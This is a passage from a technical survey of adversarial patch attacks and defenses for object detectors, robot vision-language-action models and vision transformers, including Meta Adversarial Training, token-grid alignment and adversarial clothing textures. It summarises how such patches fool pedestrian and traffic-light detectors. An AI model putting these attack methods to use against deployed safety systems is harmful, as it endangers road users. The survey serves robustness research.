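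This wide view can help a detector, since a road and a pole make a traffic light more likely. In *Role of Spatial Context in Adversarial Robustness for Object Detection*, Saha, Subramanya and colleagues (2019) showed that an attacker can also exploit it, using off-object patches, which do not overlap any object of interest, designed to stop the detector from finding one chosen category of object. They also found that limiting the detector's use of context during training made it more robust to these patches.

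Lee and Kolter (2019), in *On Physical Adversarial Patches for Object Detection*, used PGD to attack every object in view, raising YOLOv3's loss for all the true boxes at once. An earlier attack, DPatch, had instead pushed the detector to output a false box at the patch. Lee and Kolter suspected that DPatch was weak because a detector can report the patch as an object and still find everything else.

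Lee and Kolter used patches with sides of 80 to 120 pixels in 416x416 images and randomly varied their rotation and brightness during optimization. At random positions in COCO photographs, their patch lowered mAP from 55.4 to 13.8, while DPatch lowered it to 39.6. They found DPatch only marginally more harmful than a random picture of the same size, so the presence of a picture accounts for no more than about 16 of the 42 points by which their own patch lowered mAP. Random positions sometimes put the patch over an object, so the result doesn't measure only the patch's effect on distant objects.

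Maps of the detector's confidence show that the patch attracted most of the candidate boxes. When Lee and Kolter printed the patch and held it to a webcam, its influence weakened with distance. It had to be larger at the side of the picture to suppress distant objects, and it failed on those the detector was most confident about. *Empirical Evaluation of Physical Adversarial Patch Attacks Against Overhead Object Detection Models* (2022) also describes digital patches that suppressed some detections outside the area they covered.

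Whether an off-object patch is new to a model depends on where the trainer put the training patches. Chiang, Chan and Wu put a patch on every person when they trained their pedestrian detector, and Hingun and colleagues put one on every traffic sign. Neither setup included off-object patches, such as one on the wall behind a person or on the pole below a sign. On COCO, Chiang, Chan and Wu trained with patches anywhere in the image, which covers off-object patches of the same size.

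If a detector's context is limited so that pixels in a distant region cannot influence a box at all, no patch in that region, whatever its pattern or size, can change the box. But the detector also loses useful information about the scene, and limiting context does not protect against a patch on the object itself.

### Meta Adversarial Training

Metzen, Finnie and Hutmacher (2021), in *Meta Adversarial Training against Universal Patches*, trained a traffic light detector specifically against off-object patches. A universal patch takes thousands of steps to optimize, too many to repeat after every change to the model's weights. Their method, Meta Adversarial Training (MAT), instead keeps a pool of partly optimized patches and improves them throughout training:

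1. Fill the pool with patches, for example pieces of training images, and give each one its own target class and step size so that they don't all become alike.
2. For each training image, draw a few patches from the pool, put each at a random position, and keep the patch and position that cause the highest loss.
3. Improve that patch with a few gradient steps.
4. Train the model on the patched image.
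5. Move the stored patch part of the way toward the improved one.

The last step uses the formula

new stored patch = (1 - r) * stored patch + r * improved patch

with r set to 0.25. Moving only part of the way keeps a stored patch from fitting a single image too closely.

Metzen and colleagues first tested the method on a classifier for Tiny ImageNet, a collection of 64x64 photographs in 200 classes. The patches were 24x24 squares covering about 14% of the image, at random positions that could include the center. The table gives accuracy in percent, averaged over five training runs. In the row for ordinary adversarial training, each image had its own patch, optimized for five steps. Universal adversarial training, a 2018 method by Ali Shafahi and colleagues, keeps one patch and improves it one step at a time.

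| Training | No patch | Attack started from random colors | Attack started from a photograph | Worst of four attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 55 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Ordinary adversarial training | 57 | 6 | 7 | 6 |
| Universal adversarial training | 49 | 41 | 9 | 9 |
| MAT | 59 | 56 | 55 | 53 |

The model with universal adversarial training looked fairly robust until the attacker started the patch search from a piece of a photograph. The resulting patches had the same size and range of positions as those in training, so they were within the set that training searched, but the search had not found them. MAT was also more accurate under an attack that uses no gradients, with 57% accuracy compared with 27% for universal adversarial training. This makes it unlikely that MAT merely made the gradients less useful to the attacker.

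MAT's accuracy under the worst attack fell from 53% to 48% when Metzen and colleagues used a single random draw of patch and position instead of choosing the worst of five. Each draw changes both the pattern and the position, so the difference doesn't show how much the choice of position contributed.

For the traffic light detector, they pasted 64x64 patches into 1280x704 street photographs and made sure no training patch overlapped a labeled light. Each patch covered 0.45% of the image. In the table, recall is the percentage of real lights the detector found. A predicted box needed only 10% overlap with the true one to count as correct, so the mAP figures aren't comparable with AP50.

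| Training | Recall, no patch | Recall, attacked | mAP, no patch | mAP, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 47 | 37 | 41 | 9 |
| Universal adversarial training | 47 | 45 | 41 | 26 |
| MAT, pool started from random colors | 45 | 43 | 41 | 35 |
| MAT, pool started from photographs | 45 | 42 | 41 | 38 |

The patch made the undefended detector miss some real lights, but most of the damage came from false detections on or near the patch. All three adversarially trained detectors kept nearly all their recall, and MAT also prevented most of the false detections. These results are much better than the four-point gain Liu and colleagues got from adversarial training on COCO, though their patches covered far more of the image and they fitted each one to a single photograph.

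The test did not extend far beyond the training positions. Training patches could move up to 512 pixels sideways and 282 pixels up or down from the center, so they never reached the outer 96 pixels at the left and right or the outer 38 pixels at the top and bottom. Metzen and colleagues didn't report results for patches in this border or on the lights themselves. Moving a patch into the border might make little difference, because a convolutional network applies the same weights everywhere in the image. Placing a patch on a light is a larger change, because the patch can hide the lamp or distort its color, as well as mislead the detector the way a patch elsewhere in the image can.

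On Tiny ImageNet, MAT was trained only on 24x24 patches but did better than the other methods at every tested size below 40x40. A 40x40 patch has nearly three times the area of a training patch. The other methods were weak, however, and none kept more than 9% accuracy against the strongest attack even at the training size.

In *Fool the Stoplight* (2025), Pavlitska, Robb and colleagues attacked ordinary detectors on four traffic light datasets, including the one Metzen and colleagues used. They placed a patch directly under every light, two to three times as wide as the light, and optimized it to make the detector classify red lights as green. Lights in the shared dataset are 11 pixels wide on average, so a patch under a typical light would fit inside one of MAT's training squares. Attacking several lights far apart would need several patches, which MAT's single training patch does not cover.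 This attack would be worth running on a MAT detector because it targets the most dangerous mistake and keeps the patch close to the light.

### Robot models

A patch may appear anywhere in a robot's workspace, including well away from the object the robot has to pick up. *Model-agnostic Adversarial Attack and Defense for Vision-Language-Action Models* (Xu, Koh and colleagues, 2025) applied patch training to OpenVLA, a vision-language-action model that takes a camera image and a written instruction and returns movements for a robot arm.

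They retrained only the visual encoder, the part that turns the image into lists of numbers called embeddings. The training loss is

a * |E(v) - E0(v)|^2 + (1 - a) * |E(v with patch) - E0(v)|^2

where v is the image, E0 is the original encoder, E is the retrained one and a is 0.5. The first term keeps the embeddings of clean images as they were. The second pulls the embeddings of patched images toward those of the same images without the patch. The rest of the robot model can then stay unchanged. Xu and colleagues warned that a training patch may happen to cover an important object, which could harm the encoder, since the loss then demands features of something the image no longer shows.

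The training patches came from their own attack, EDPA, which is designed to move the embeddings as far as possible from their clean values and break their match with the instruction. The tests added two attacks not used in training, both published by Taowen Wang and colleagues in 2024. UADA pushes the predicted action as far as it can from the correct one, and UPA disrupts the arm's direction of movement. All patches were 50x50 pixels in 224x224 images, about 5% of the area.

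The table gives the percentage of simulated tasks the robot failed, averaged over the four task groups in the LIBERO benchmark. Each group has ten tasks. The robot attempted each task 50 times, and Xu and colleagues repeated the whole test with three random seeds.

| Patch | Original encoder | Patch-trained encoder |
|---|---|---|
| None | 25.3 | 26.8 |
| Random noise | 46.7 | 27.2 |
| EDPA, used in training | 100.0 | 65.8 |
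| UPA, not used in training | 97.4 | 61.4 |
| UADA, not used in training | 97.4 | 78.3 |

Some of the resistance carried over to both new attacks. The trained encoder did slightly better against UPA than against the attack it had trained on, but the robot still failed more than three-quarters of the tasks under UADA. On the longest tasks, the failure rate under UADA was 97.4%, compared with 99.6% before training. If Xu and colleagues made the test patches for the original encoder, patches optimized against the retrained one could do more damage.

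Random noise hardly affected the trained encoder, so most of the remaining failures must come from the patterns on the patches, not from the parts of the scene the patches hide.

UADA and UPA are new attacks, but their patches have the same area and shape as the training patches and can use the same colors, so training covered them in every position where it allowed a patch. Their success therefore suggests that training did not search well enough for effective patches. The retraining updated a single universal patch one step at a time and replaced it with random colors every 1,000 rounds. Universal adversarial training also updated one patch in single steps, and on Tiny ImageNet it failed when the attacker started from a photograph. Training on a pool of varied patches, as MAT does, might help the robot model too.

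The experiment doesn't test larger patches, other shapes, several patches at once, or an attacker who looks for the best place to put the patch. *Partially Observable Adversarial Patch Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models in Robotics* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack that uses the model's attention maps to find regions that matter for the instruction, then optimizes the pattern there.

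A patch far from the target object can stop a robot, perhaps because the patch looks somewhat like a robot arm. Xu and colleagues noticed this resemblance in patches from all three attacks. They suggested that the encoder had overfitted to the appearance of arms, because an arm fills much of almost every training image. *Defending Vision-Language-Action Models against Transferable Attacks via Visual-Proprioceptive Consistency* (2026) supports this with an analysis of the encoder's features, in which a patch produced strong robot-like features at its own location, as if a second robot were there.

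## Vision transformers and the alignment of patches with tokens

Most of the patch-trained models described so far are convolutional networks, but the visual encoder that Xu and colleagues retrained for a robot arm consists of vision transformers. These models first cut an image into a grid of squares, so an adversarial patch's position relative to the grid can matter, along with its position in the scene.

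### Tokens and attention

A typical vision transformer (ViT) classifies a 224x224 image in five steps:

1. Cut the image into a 14 by 14 grid of squares, each 16x16 pixels. Research papers often call these squares patches, but "token" avoids confusion with adversarial patches.
2. Convert the 768 color values in each square into a list of numbers, the token's embedding, using one linear formula, and add a code for the square's position.
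3. Add a class token, which has no pixels of its own and collects information about the whole image.
4. Pass the 197 tokens through a series of layers that mix them by attention.
5. Predict the class from the final state of the class token.

An attention layer computes a query, a key and a value from each token, all of them lists of numbers. The output for token i is a weighted average of all the values:

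output(i) = sum over j of a(i,j) * value(j)

a(i,j) = exp(z(i,j)) / sum over k of exp(z(i,k))

The score z(i,j) is the dot product of query i and key j, divided by the square root of their dimension. Because the weights add up to 1, a token can gain weight only if others lose it. If one token has a score of 10 and the other 196 have a score of 0, that token receives 99% of the weight and the rest of the image has almost no weight in the average.

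An attacker who controls all 256 pixels of a token controls everything that enters its embedding except the position code. Lovisotto, Finnie and colleagues (2022) explained in *Give Me Your Attention* how this can give one token a high score with nearly every query. In trained transformers, the queries often form one cluster and the keys another, far away, so moving one key toward the queries raises its score with all of them. If queries and keys were intermingled, moving a key closer to some queries would move it further from others. Large weights and long embeddings amplify the effect, so a small change to the token is enough.

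Ordinary PGD tends to miss this weakness. Lovisotto and colleagues found that the gradient through the attention weights was typically about 20 times smaller than the gradient through the values, so they added a term to the attack's loss that directly rewards high attention scores for the patched token. ViT-B, a standard mid-sized model, had an accuracy of 85.0% without a patch. With a 16x16 patch exactly covering the top left token, its accuracy fell to 13.5% under plain PGD, 3.1% with momentum added, and 0.1% with the attention term as well.

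They also attacked DETR, a detector that applies attention to features from a convolutional network. They centered a patch on the part of the image that feeds one chosen token. In one version of DETR, a 64x64 patch covering less than 0.64% of the image lowered mAP from 54.4 to 2.1. They excluded boxes that mostly overlapped the patch, so the drop reflects worse detection elsewhere in the image.

### Evidence that attention is responsible

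In *Are Vision Transformers Robust to Patch Perturbations?*, Gu, Tresp and Qin (2021) compared transformers with convolutional networks of similar size that they had trained in the same way. The transformers were DeiT models, which are trained only on ImageNet. The table gives the fooling rate, the percentage of correctly classified images that a model misclassifies after an attack. Each optimized patch covered exactly one token. For comparison, Gu et al. also damaged 32 tokens at once with ordinary corruptions such as noise and blur.

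| Model | 32 corrupted tokens | One optimized token | Two optimized tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | 3.7 | 30.6 | 59.3 |
| DeiT-small | 1.8 | 61.5 | 95.4 |
| ResNet18 | 6.8 | 39.4 | 73.8 |
| DeiT-tiny | 6.4 | 63.3 | 95.8 |

DeiT-small is more robust than ResNet50 when a sixth of the image is corrupted, but it is twice as easy to fool with a single optimized token. Its attention maps suggest that this is because it largely ignores corrupted tokens, while optimized tokens draw its attention away from the object.

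Two other results support this explanation. Mixer, a network that uses the same kind of tokens but no attention, had a fooling rate of 31.4%, about the same as ResNet50. Dividing all scores by a number greater than 1 before computing the weights made DeiT more resistant. In the example above, dividing by 2 would reduce the patched token's share from 99% to 43%.

*Patch-Fool* (Fu, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) used attention both to choose the token and to optimize its content. The attack adds up the attention each token receives in the fifth layer and replaces the token with the highest total. It reduced the accuracy of DeiT-S, the same small model, to 6.25%, while the strongest version of the attack on ResNet-50 reduced that model's accuracy to 24.00%.

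These comparisons exaggerate the advantage of convolutional networks, because the attacks on those networks were too weak. In *On the interplay of adversarial robustness and architecture components*, Croce and Hein (2022) used a stronger attack on different test images, which reduced accuracy to 0% for DeiT-S and 1.2% for ResNet-50.

### The geometry of alignment

A patch is aligned if its edges coincide with the edges of tokens. If a 224x224 image is divided into 16x16 tokens, a 16x16 patch can go in 43,681 positions (209 columns by 209 rows), of which only 196, or 0.45%, are aligned. The patch overlaps four tokens at 87% of the positions, and 3.7 on average. If it is centered on a point where four tokens meet, it covers a quarter of each, so the attacker controls 192 color values in each of the four tokens instead of all 768 in one.

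A 32x32 patch has 37,249 possible positions. In 169 of them, it aligns with the token grid and covers four whole tokens. When neither its rows nor its columns line up with the grid, it covers one whole token and parts of eight others. Any square patch with sides of at least 31 pixels contains a whole 16x16 token wherever it lies, so alignment should matter most for small patches.

The grid applies to the image after the model has resized it. If a camera picture is four times as wide as the model's input, a 16x16-pixel token covers 64x64 camera pixels. *Steal the Patch Size* (2026) describes how an outsider can work out the token spacing from the periodic errors that vision-language models make when they count the cells of a drawn grid. But someone who puts a sticker on a wall can't control where the sticker's edges will fall in each photograph.

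Partial control of a token is weaker but still dangerous. Lovisotto and colleagues shrank their patch while keeping it inside the top left token:

| Patch | Share of the token | ViT-B accuracy (%) | DeiT-B accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 85.0 | 82.0 |
| 8x8 | 25% | 50.1 | 65.3 |
| 10x10 | 39% | 22.3 | 52.8 |
| 12x12 | 56% | 6.3 | 39.2 |
| 14x14 | 77% | 1.9 | 24.2 |
| 16x16 | 100% | 0.1 | 13.1 |

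A 16x16 patch centered on a grid crossing covers a quarter of each of four tokens. An experiment by Fu and colleagues suggests that such a patch could be effective. They let the attacker change 0.5% of the image's pixels, about as many as one token contains. DeiT-S had 7.9% accuracy when all these pixels lay in one token, 3.6% when the attacker could spread them over four, and 1.4% over 16. An attacker therefore does not need full control of a token, although the attacker in this test could choose the most useful pixels, which a solid square does not allow.

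### Moving an aligned patch

Gu and colleagues also optimized patches for one token and then moved them unchanged. After a shift of one pixel sideways or down, the patches fooled DeiT-small on only about 0.3% of images. After a shift of 16 pixels, which put them exactly over the next token, they fooled it on about 8%. For DeiT-tiny, the figures were about 2.5% and 29%. Gu and colleagues called the realigned patches highly effective, but this overstates the result for DeiT-small, which the patches fooled on 61.5% of images in their original position.

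This could mean that the attacker needs a whole token, or only that a finished pattern's effect depends on where the grid cuts it. A second test by Gu and colleagues, with patches of 112x112 pixels, suggests the latter. A patch of this size still covers 42 whole tokens when shifted by 4 pixels in one direction, but it then fooled DeiT-small on only about 5% of images, compared with about 35% after a shift of 16 pixels. The patch covered many whole tokens in both cases, but after the smaller shift the grid cut the pattern in the wrong places.

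Karmon and colleagues found in 2018 that image-specific patches for convolutional networks are just as brittle. A patch's failure after a one-pixel shift is therefore weak evidence that the model is safe at the new position. When Gu and colleagues attacked DeiT-small with 16x16 patches at random positions, the fooling rate was 47.9%. This is lower than the 61.5% for aligned patches but more than a hundred times the rate for a patch moved by one pixel.

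### Attacks optimized for unaligned positions

Croce and Hein compared the 196 aligned positions of a 16x16 patch with the 169 positions centered on grid crossings. Their attack optimizes a patch at every position for 20 steps, keeps the 20% of positions with the highest loss, and continues there for another 480 steps. An image counts as an error if the attack succeeds at any position.

The tests covered ordinary models and models trained on faint whole-image noise of up to 4 levels. XCiT-S is a transformer variant that uses convolutions to pass information between neighboring tokens. The table shows percent accuracy on 1,000 ImageNet images.

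| Model | Training | Aligned patches | Unaligned patches | Worst of both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeiT-S | ordinary | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| XCiT-S | ordinary | 6.7 | 4.9 | 4.1 |
| DeiT-S | faint noise | 24.7 | 22.5 | 21.4 |
| XCiT-S | faint noise | 20.4 | 20.1 | 18.7 |
| ResNet-50 | faint noise | 15.3 | 17.4 | 14.5 |

An attacker who optimizes the patch for unaligned positions, and can choose among them, loses no measurable effectiveness. This is consistent with the lower fooling rate that Gu and colleagues found at random positions. Croce and Hein also saw much higher losses for aligned patches on the ordinary DeiT-S, so a patch at a typical unaligned position probably does less harm to that model. But the attacker needs only one position that works, and every test image had one. Since accuracy can't fall below zero, this row can't show which kind of position is more harmful.

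For the noise-trained models, the differences are too small to show an effect of the grid. Unaligned patches did 2.2 points more damage than aligned ones to DeiT-S, but aligned patches did 2.1 points more damage to ResNet-50, which has no tokens. A gap of this size can evidently arise just from testing two different sets of positions.

Training on faint noise raised DeiT-S's accuracy from 0% to 21.4% against patches it had never seen, at either kind of position. Fu and colleagues found a similar gain for the smaller DeiT-Ti, from 4.0% to 22.5% against one token-aligned patch, but its accuracy was only 6.3% against two. Noise training is therefore no substitute for patch training here either. Croce and Hein tested only two of the 256 ways a 16x16 patch can lie relative to the grid, and none of the models they compared had been trained on patches.

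### Patches that need no alignment

Shao (2023) argued in *Random Position Adversarial Patch for Vision Transformers* that earlier attacks on transformers were impractical in the physical world because they depended on alignment. Shao's method trains a small convolutional network to turn random numbers into a patch. Each training step pastes the patch at a random position in an image and updates the network using the gradient from the classifier under attack, which stays fixed. The result is a universal patch that pushes any image toward one chosen class.

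The table gives the percentage of images that the model assigned to the chosen class. Swin is a transformer that applies attention within small windows and moves the windows from layer to layer.

| Model | 48x48 | 64x64 | 80x80 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B | 6.7 | 69.6 | 97.1 |
| ViT-L | 2.7 | 64.3 | 88.7 |
| Swin-B | 59.5 | 96.8 | 99.6 |

The attack works at random positions, but its patches are much larger than a token. With 16x16 tokens, a 48x48 patch contains at least four whole tokens wherever it is placed, and an 80x80 patch contains at least 16. The experiment shows that a pattern can work regardless of how it lines up with the token grid, but not that a small patch can work without covering a whole token. Shao also didn't compare the generating network with ordinary PGD at random positions, so it is unclear whether the network was necessary.

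Swin is the weakest model in Shao's test, but Gu and colleagues found it as robust as convolutional networks. They suggested that its windows prevent one token from drawing attention from the whole image. The earlier attack used a small patch fitted to each image, while Shao's used one large pattern for all images, so resistance to one does not necessarily mean resistance to the other.

More recent attacks also vary the patch's position. *When Robots Obey the Patch* (2025) optimizes one patch over random placements against robot models. *Seeing Isn't Believing* (2025) compares random and central positions with positions chosen from a map of the regions that most affect the prediction. On German traffic signs, the map-based positions always gave the highest success rate, for both 32x32 and 64x64 patches. Gu and colleagues, by contrast, found DeiT about equally vulnerable everywhere. Both the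 grid and the image content under the patch can evidently affect a transformer's vulnerability, but neither experiment isolates alignment.

### Training and testing off the grid

A transformer trained only on aligned 16x16 patches has seen patches at 196 of 43,681 possible positions. By the inclusion rule, its training covers any smaller patch that fits inside one token, but not unaligned 16x16 patches. A trainer can create this gap by accident by moving the training patch in 16-pixel steps to save computation, because a patch that starts in the corner of the image then always stays aligned with the tokens. DOA avoids this problem on faces by using 5-pixel steps.

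The simplest remedy is to train with patches at random positions. Another is to train with 32x32 patches aligned with the token grid. Every 16x16 patch fits inside a block of two by two tokens, so the 169 aligned blocks cover all 43,681 positions of the smaller patch. However, each training patch then hides four times as much of the image as a 16x16 patch does.

Testing such a model only on aligned patches would not reveal its weakness to unaligned ones. Moving a patch optimized for an aligned position off the grid would be worse, because the attack would fail even against an undefended transformer and so make the model look robust. The tester has to optimize a new patch at each unaligned position.

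Some defenses rely on the fact that a finished adversarial pattern can fail when the input is altered. *Adversarially Robust Few-Shot Anomaly Detection with Vision Foundation Models* (2025) proposes shifting the image by several amounts and taking the median of the results, because some shifts may leave an attack partly aligned with the tokens. This should help against a patch made for one fixed grid, but an attacker who knows about the shifts can optimize over all of them, much as Shao optimized over random positions. *STRAP-ViT* (2026) separates out certain tokens and applies random transformations to them, so it too leaves open what adversarial training on patches would achieve.

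There is very little direct evidence on patch-trained transformers. Hingun and colleagues trained a DINO detector in 2022 that resisted patches on traffic signs. The signs could appear anywhere in a photograph, but the study didn't compare patch positions relative to a token grid. Xu and colleagues used a robot encoder that divides its images into 14x14 tokens, so their 50x50 patches always contained at least four whole tokens. They also reported no comparison by alignment. Nobody seems to have published the simplest test, which would be to train one transformer on aligned patches and another on patches at random positions, then attack both with small patches optimized off the grid.

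## Clothing textures that cover most of a person

An adversarial texture is an optimized pattern that covers most of an object's surface, such as one printed on a shirt and trousers. A detector trained on small square patches must then handle a pattern that is much larger, follows the outline of the body and is visible from every side.

Attackers turned to whole garments because a single patch on clothing works only when it faces the camera. *Adversarial Texture for Fooling Person Detectors in the Physical World* (2022) explains that from other angles, the camera may capture only a segment of a heavily deformed patch.

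Three attacks on person detectors serve as the usual tests:

- AdvPatch is the square patch of Thys and colleagues, held in front of the body.
- AdvTexture, from 2022, is a pattern that repeats across the cloth, so a tailor can cut a garment from any part of it.
- AdvCaT, from 2023, restricts the pattern to shapes and colors that look like ordinary camouflage.

Each attack produces one universal pattern. Researchers test the two textures digitally by dressing a 3D model of a person in the pattern and rendering the model onto background photographs. They use 376 photographs to optimize the pattern and another 130 to test it.

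Clothing hides much less of a person than an opaque square of the same area, because the head, hands and outline stay visible. In tests by Zhang, Hu and colleagues, an undefended Faster R-CNN had an AP50 of 88.5% when the clothes had a random texture and 0.03% when the texture was optimized, so the pattern causes almost all of the failure.

### How PBCAT trains a detector

PBCAT, the method of Li and colleagues, trains on small patches but aims to protect against textures as well. It combines strong changes in a small area with faint noise over the whole image:

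x' = x + M * p + n

Here p is the patch pattern, which may change each color value by up to 64 of the 255 levels, and n is the noise, which may change it by up to 4. The mask M is 1 only in selected parts of each patch. Training on a batch of images works as follows:

1. Give each labeled object a 50% chance of receiving a square patch, and place the patch at random near the center of the object's box, so that the detector can't read the box off the patch.
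2. Run the detector and compute the gradients for its weights and for the image's pixels in the same pass.
3. Update the weights.
4. Move the patch values by 8 levels and the noise by 4 levels in the direction that raises the loss, then pull any value that exceeds its limit back to it.
5. Divide each square into an 8 by 8 grid of sub-patches, average the size of the gradient within each, and keep the 32 sub-patches with the largest averages.
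6. Add these sub-patches and the noise to the image and return to step 2. Move on to the next batch after eight passes.

Step 5 concentrates the patch where the detector is most sensitive. It also replaces the solid square with an irregular group of small squares.

Computing both gradients in one pass limits the extra training time. Training a Faster R-CNN took 44 hours on eight graphics cards, compared with 34 hours for training on noise alone.

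The square's side is 28% of the box's diagonal, compared with 20% for AdvPatch, so the half of the square that PBCAT keeps has the same area as an AdvPatch square. For a standing person whose box is 2.5 times as tall as it is wide, that half covers about 12% of the box. A garment differs from PBCAT's training patches in area, shape and color, because its colors are not limited to 64 levels from the original.

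### What each part contributes

The table combines the main comparison by Li and colleagues with two of their ablations, which are experiments that remove or replace one part of a method at a time. It shows the AP50 of Faster R-CNN in percent, and every attack is adaptive. The noise-only detector comes from earlier work by some of the same researchers.

| Training | AdvPatch | AdvTexture | AdvCaT |
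|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 37.3 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| Square patches only | 35.4 | 1.6 | 0.8 |
| Noise only | 56.1 | 30.5 | 39.6 |
| Square patches and noise | 72.8 | 24.9 | 19.5 |
| Random half of the sub-patches, and noise | 59.0 | 14.2 | 47.0 |
| Half with the largest gradients, and noise (PBCAT) | 77.6 | 60.2 | 56.4 |

The paper gives the full method's figure against AdvTexture as 60.2 in the main results and two of the ablations, but as 63.3 in the two ablations used here. Li and colleagues don't explain the difference, which is too small to affect the comparison.

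PBCAT resists both textures far better than any other method in the comparison. Ten defenses without adversarial training, most of which mask suspicious regions or filter the network's features, scored 6.0 or less against each texture. On unattacked INRIA pedestrian photographs, PBCAT scored 95.4, slightly below the 96.2 for ordinary training.

Training on solid square patches alone gave the detector essentially no resistance, even to AdvPatch. With this recipe, adding the squares to noise training raised the detector's score against AdvPatch by 17 points but lowered it by 6 points against AdvTexture and by 20 against AdvCaT, which are both clothing textures.

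Breaking up the square and using a random half of the sub-patches raised the score against AdvCaT from 19.5 to 47.0 but lowered the scores against the other two attacks by more than 10 points. Choosing the sub-patches by gradient improved all three scores, most of all the one against AdvTexture. Li and colleagues argue that combining local patches with noise keeps the detector from overfitting to patches, but their results suggest that noise does this only if training also selects the patch's most harmful parts.

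Some of the resistance to textures may come from the backbone, the part of the detector that extracts image features. PBCAT starts with a backbone that other researchers had trained on ImageNet against faint noise. Another noise-trained detector in the comparison, which lacked such a backbone, scored close to the table's noise-only detector against AdvPatch (54.6) and AdvCaT (34.5), but only 1.4 against AdvTexture. The two noise-trained detectors also used different training methods, so the backbone may not explain the whole gap.

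### Patch training in general

The poor result for square patches alone is weak evidence against patch training in general. AdvPatch can use any colors, while the colors of PBCAT's training patches were limited. If the square in this ablation had the default size, it was larger than an AdvPatch square, so the color limit is probably the main reason AdvPatch counts as unseen.

PBCAT's search for training patches was also brief, with one attack step per weight update compared with 30 or 50 for DOA. The pedestrian detector of Chiang, Chan and Wu, trained on patches with free colors, did much better against patches. Nobody seems to have tested that detector, or one trained with Meta Adversarial Training, against clothing, so it is unknown whether a thorough search over patches with free colors would transfer to garments without added noise.

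PBCAT's scores also depend heavily on the number of sub-patches and the share of them kept in training, as the table below shows.

| Sub-patches | Share kept | AdvPatch | AdvTexture | AdvCaT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 50% | 78.3 | 50.8 | 46.2 |
| 64 | 30% | 51.3 | 43.7 | 52.6 |
| 64 | 50% | 77.6 | 60.2 | 56.4 |
| 64 | 70% | 63.0 | 19.0 | 43.7 |
| One per pixel | 50% | 67.4 | 20.4 | 59.4 |

Keeping 70% of the sub-patches instead of 50% lowered the score against AdvTexture by 41 points. Someone who had never seen AdvTexture would have had no obvious reason to choose 50%. Li and colleagues compared the settings on the same three attacks used for their main results, so scores could be noticeably lower for a garment that wasn't used to choose the settings. The tables also give one score per setting, with no spread over repeated training runs.

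Resistance to small patches is also limited. Li and colleagues fitted separate patches to the objects in COCO photographs, each covering 1% to 5% of the object's box, and optimized them for 200 steps. Against these patches, PBCAT's AP50 for people was 34.5, compared with 30.1 for noise-only training and 17.5 for ordinary training. The patches were smaller than the training patches, so their size can't explain the low score. It may be low because COCO is a harder dataset than INRIA and because these patches were image-specific, unlike AdvPatch and the textures.

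### Why larger training patches did not help

Enlarging the training patch is the obvious remedy when a garment is too large for it. Li and colleagues tried this with 16 sub-patches per square.

| Side, as a share of the box's diagonal | AdvPatch | AdvTexture | AdvCaT |
|---|---|---|---|
| 28% | 78.3 | 50.8 | 46.2 |
| 42% | 80.4 | 49.1 | 38.5 |
| 57% | 63.4 | 24.6 | 43.6 |

Doubling the side of the training patch halved the score against AdvTexture and lowered the score against AdvPatch by 15 points. The score against AdvPatch rose slightly at the intermediate size, so resistance to it doesn't decline steadily as the training patch grows.

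Li and colleagues describe the result as a collapse of training. They guess that the model may have too little capacity, or that a large patch with unrestricted content may destroy the information about the whole object.

The second guess has some support. For a person whose box is 2.5 times as tall as wide, the largest square is about 1.5 times as wide as the box. The sub-patches that training keeps add up to about 46% of the box's area, although some of them fall outside it. Even a limit of 64 levels lets an attacker erase detail, because darkening one pixel and brightening its neighbor can remove a difference of up to 128 levels between them.

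But the explanation doesn't fit the paper's settings well. The default limit restricted the patches, and strong contrasts in the image still showed through. Training left half of each square almost unchanged and put no patch on half of the objects. When the side length doubled, the score against AdvCaT fell by only 2.6 points. If the detector had failed to learn what people look like, it should have done much worse against both garments.

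Training on large patches does not always ruin a detector. *Higher-Order Adversarial Patches for Real-Time Object Detectors* trained YOLOv10 with opaque patches almost as wide as a person's bounding box, placed on about a quarter of the people. The detector's average precision on unpatched images, on a stricter measure than AP50, stayed at 0.58 or 0.59 through five rounds of training.

That experiment used premade patches instead of optimizing new ones as the detector learned, which made the detector's task easier. When each round of training used only the latest patch, newly optimized patches still lowered average precision by up to 0.16 more than plain grey ones did. Training on several patches, including those from all earlier rounds, helped, but the paper concludes that adversarial training alone is not enough.

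PBCAT's collapse may therefore be due more to optimization than to lost information. A larger patch gives the attack more values to choose, so one step per update may no longer produce useful training examples. Measuring the large-patch detector's accuracy on unpatched images, which Li and colleagues left out of the ablation, would help decide between these explanations. So would training a detector with random patterns of the same size and strength, which would remove as much information without requiring any search.

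### Results on other detectors

Li and colleagues repeated the main comparison on FCOS, a single-stage detector, and DN-DETR, which uses a transformer. For both, they lowered the limit on patch changes to 32 levels and shortened the patch's side to 20% of the diagonal.

| Detector | Training | AdvPatch | AdvTexture | AdvCaT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FCOS | Ordinary | 53.9 | 0.0 | 0.1 |
| FCOS | Noise only | 29.9 | 30.1 | 17.7 |
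| FCOS | PBCAT | 58.0 | 55.1 | 26.0 |
| DN-DETR | Ordinary | 2.4 | 0.3 | 2.8 |
| DN-DETR | Noise only | 23.5 | 0.0 | 0.1 |
| DN-DETR | PBCAT | 56.3 | 16.8 | 56.8 |

PBCAT has the highest score in every column for both detectors, which supports the claim that the method isn't specific to Faster R-CNN. But the level of protection varies widely. FCOS resisted AdvTexture fairly well and AdvCaT poorly, while DN-DETR showed the reverse pattern. A good score against one garment therefore doesn't reliably predict a good score against another, even when both cover the same parts of the body.

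Noise-only training was even less consistent. It gave DN-DETR no resistance to either texture, and it lowered FCOS's score against AdvPatch by 24 points compared with ordinary training. On FCOS against AdvPatch, PBCAT therefore scores 28 points higher than noise-only training but only 4 points higher than ordinary training.

### Garments with fewer restrictions

AdvTexture must repeat across the cloth, and AdvCaT must look like camouflage. These restrictions make the garments easier to produce or less conspicuous, but weaken the attack. Zhang, Hu and colleagues removed both restrictions and optimized every pixel of the clothing separately.

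Their adaptive garment reduced the AP50 of noise-trained Faster R-CNN to 6.0 and that of noise-trained FCOS to 5.2. In the tests by Li and colleagues, noise-trained Faster R-CNN had scored 30.5 and 39.6 against the two restricted textures. Differences between the tests may explain part of the gap, but most of this detector's apparent resistance to clothing probably depended on the restrictions. The attack also had to be adaptive, since a garment optimized against the undefended Faster R-CNN left the noise-trained one with a score of 62.7.

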